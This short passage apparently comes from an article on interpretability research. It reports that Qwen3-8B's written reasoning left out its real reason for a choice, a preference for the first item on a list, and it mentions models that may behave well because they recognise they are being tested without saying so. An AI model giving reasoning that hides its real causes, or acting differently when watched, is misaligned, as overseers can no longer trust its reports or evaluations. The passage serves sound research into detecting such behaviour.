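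A model's written reasoning can also omit a cause that an edit reveals. When Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that these findings describe the model's internal computation or its training data. Their test covers only questions that researchers can answer by editing the prompt. Activation-reading tools would be most useful where no such edit exists, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.
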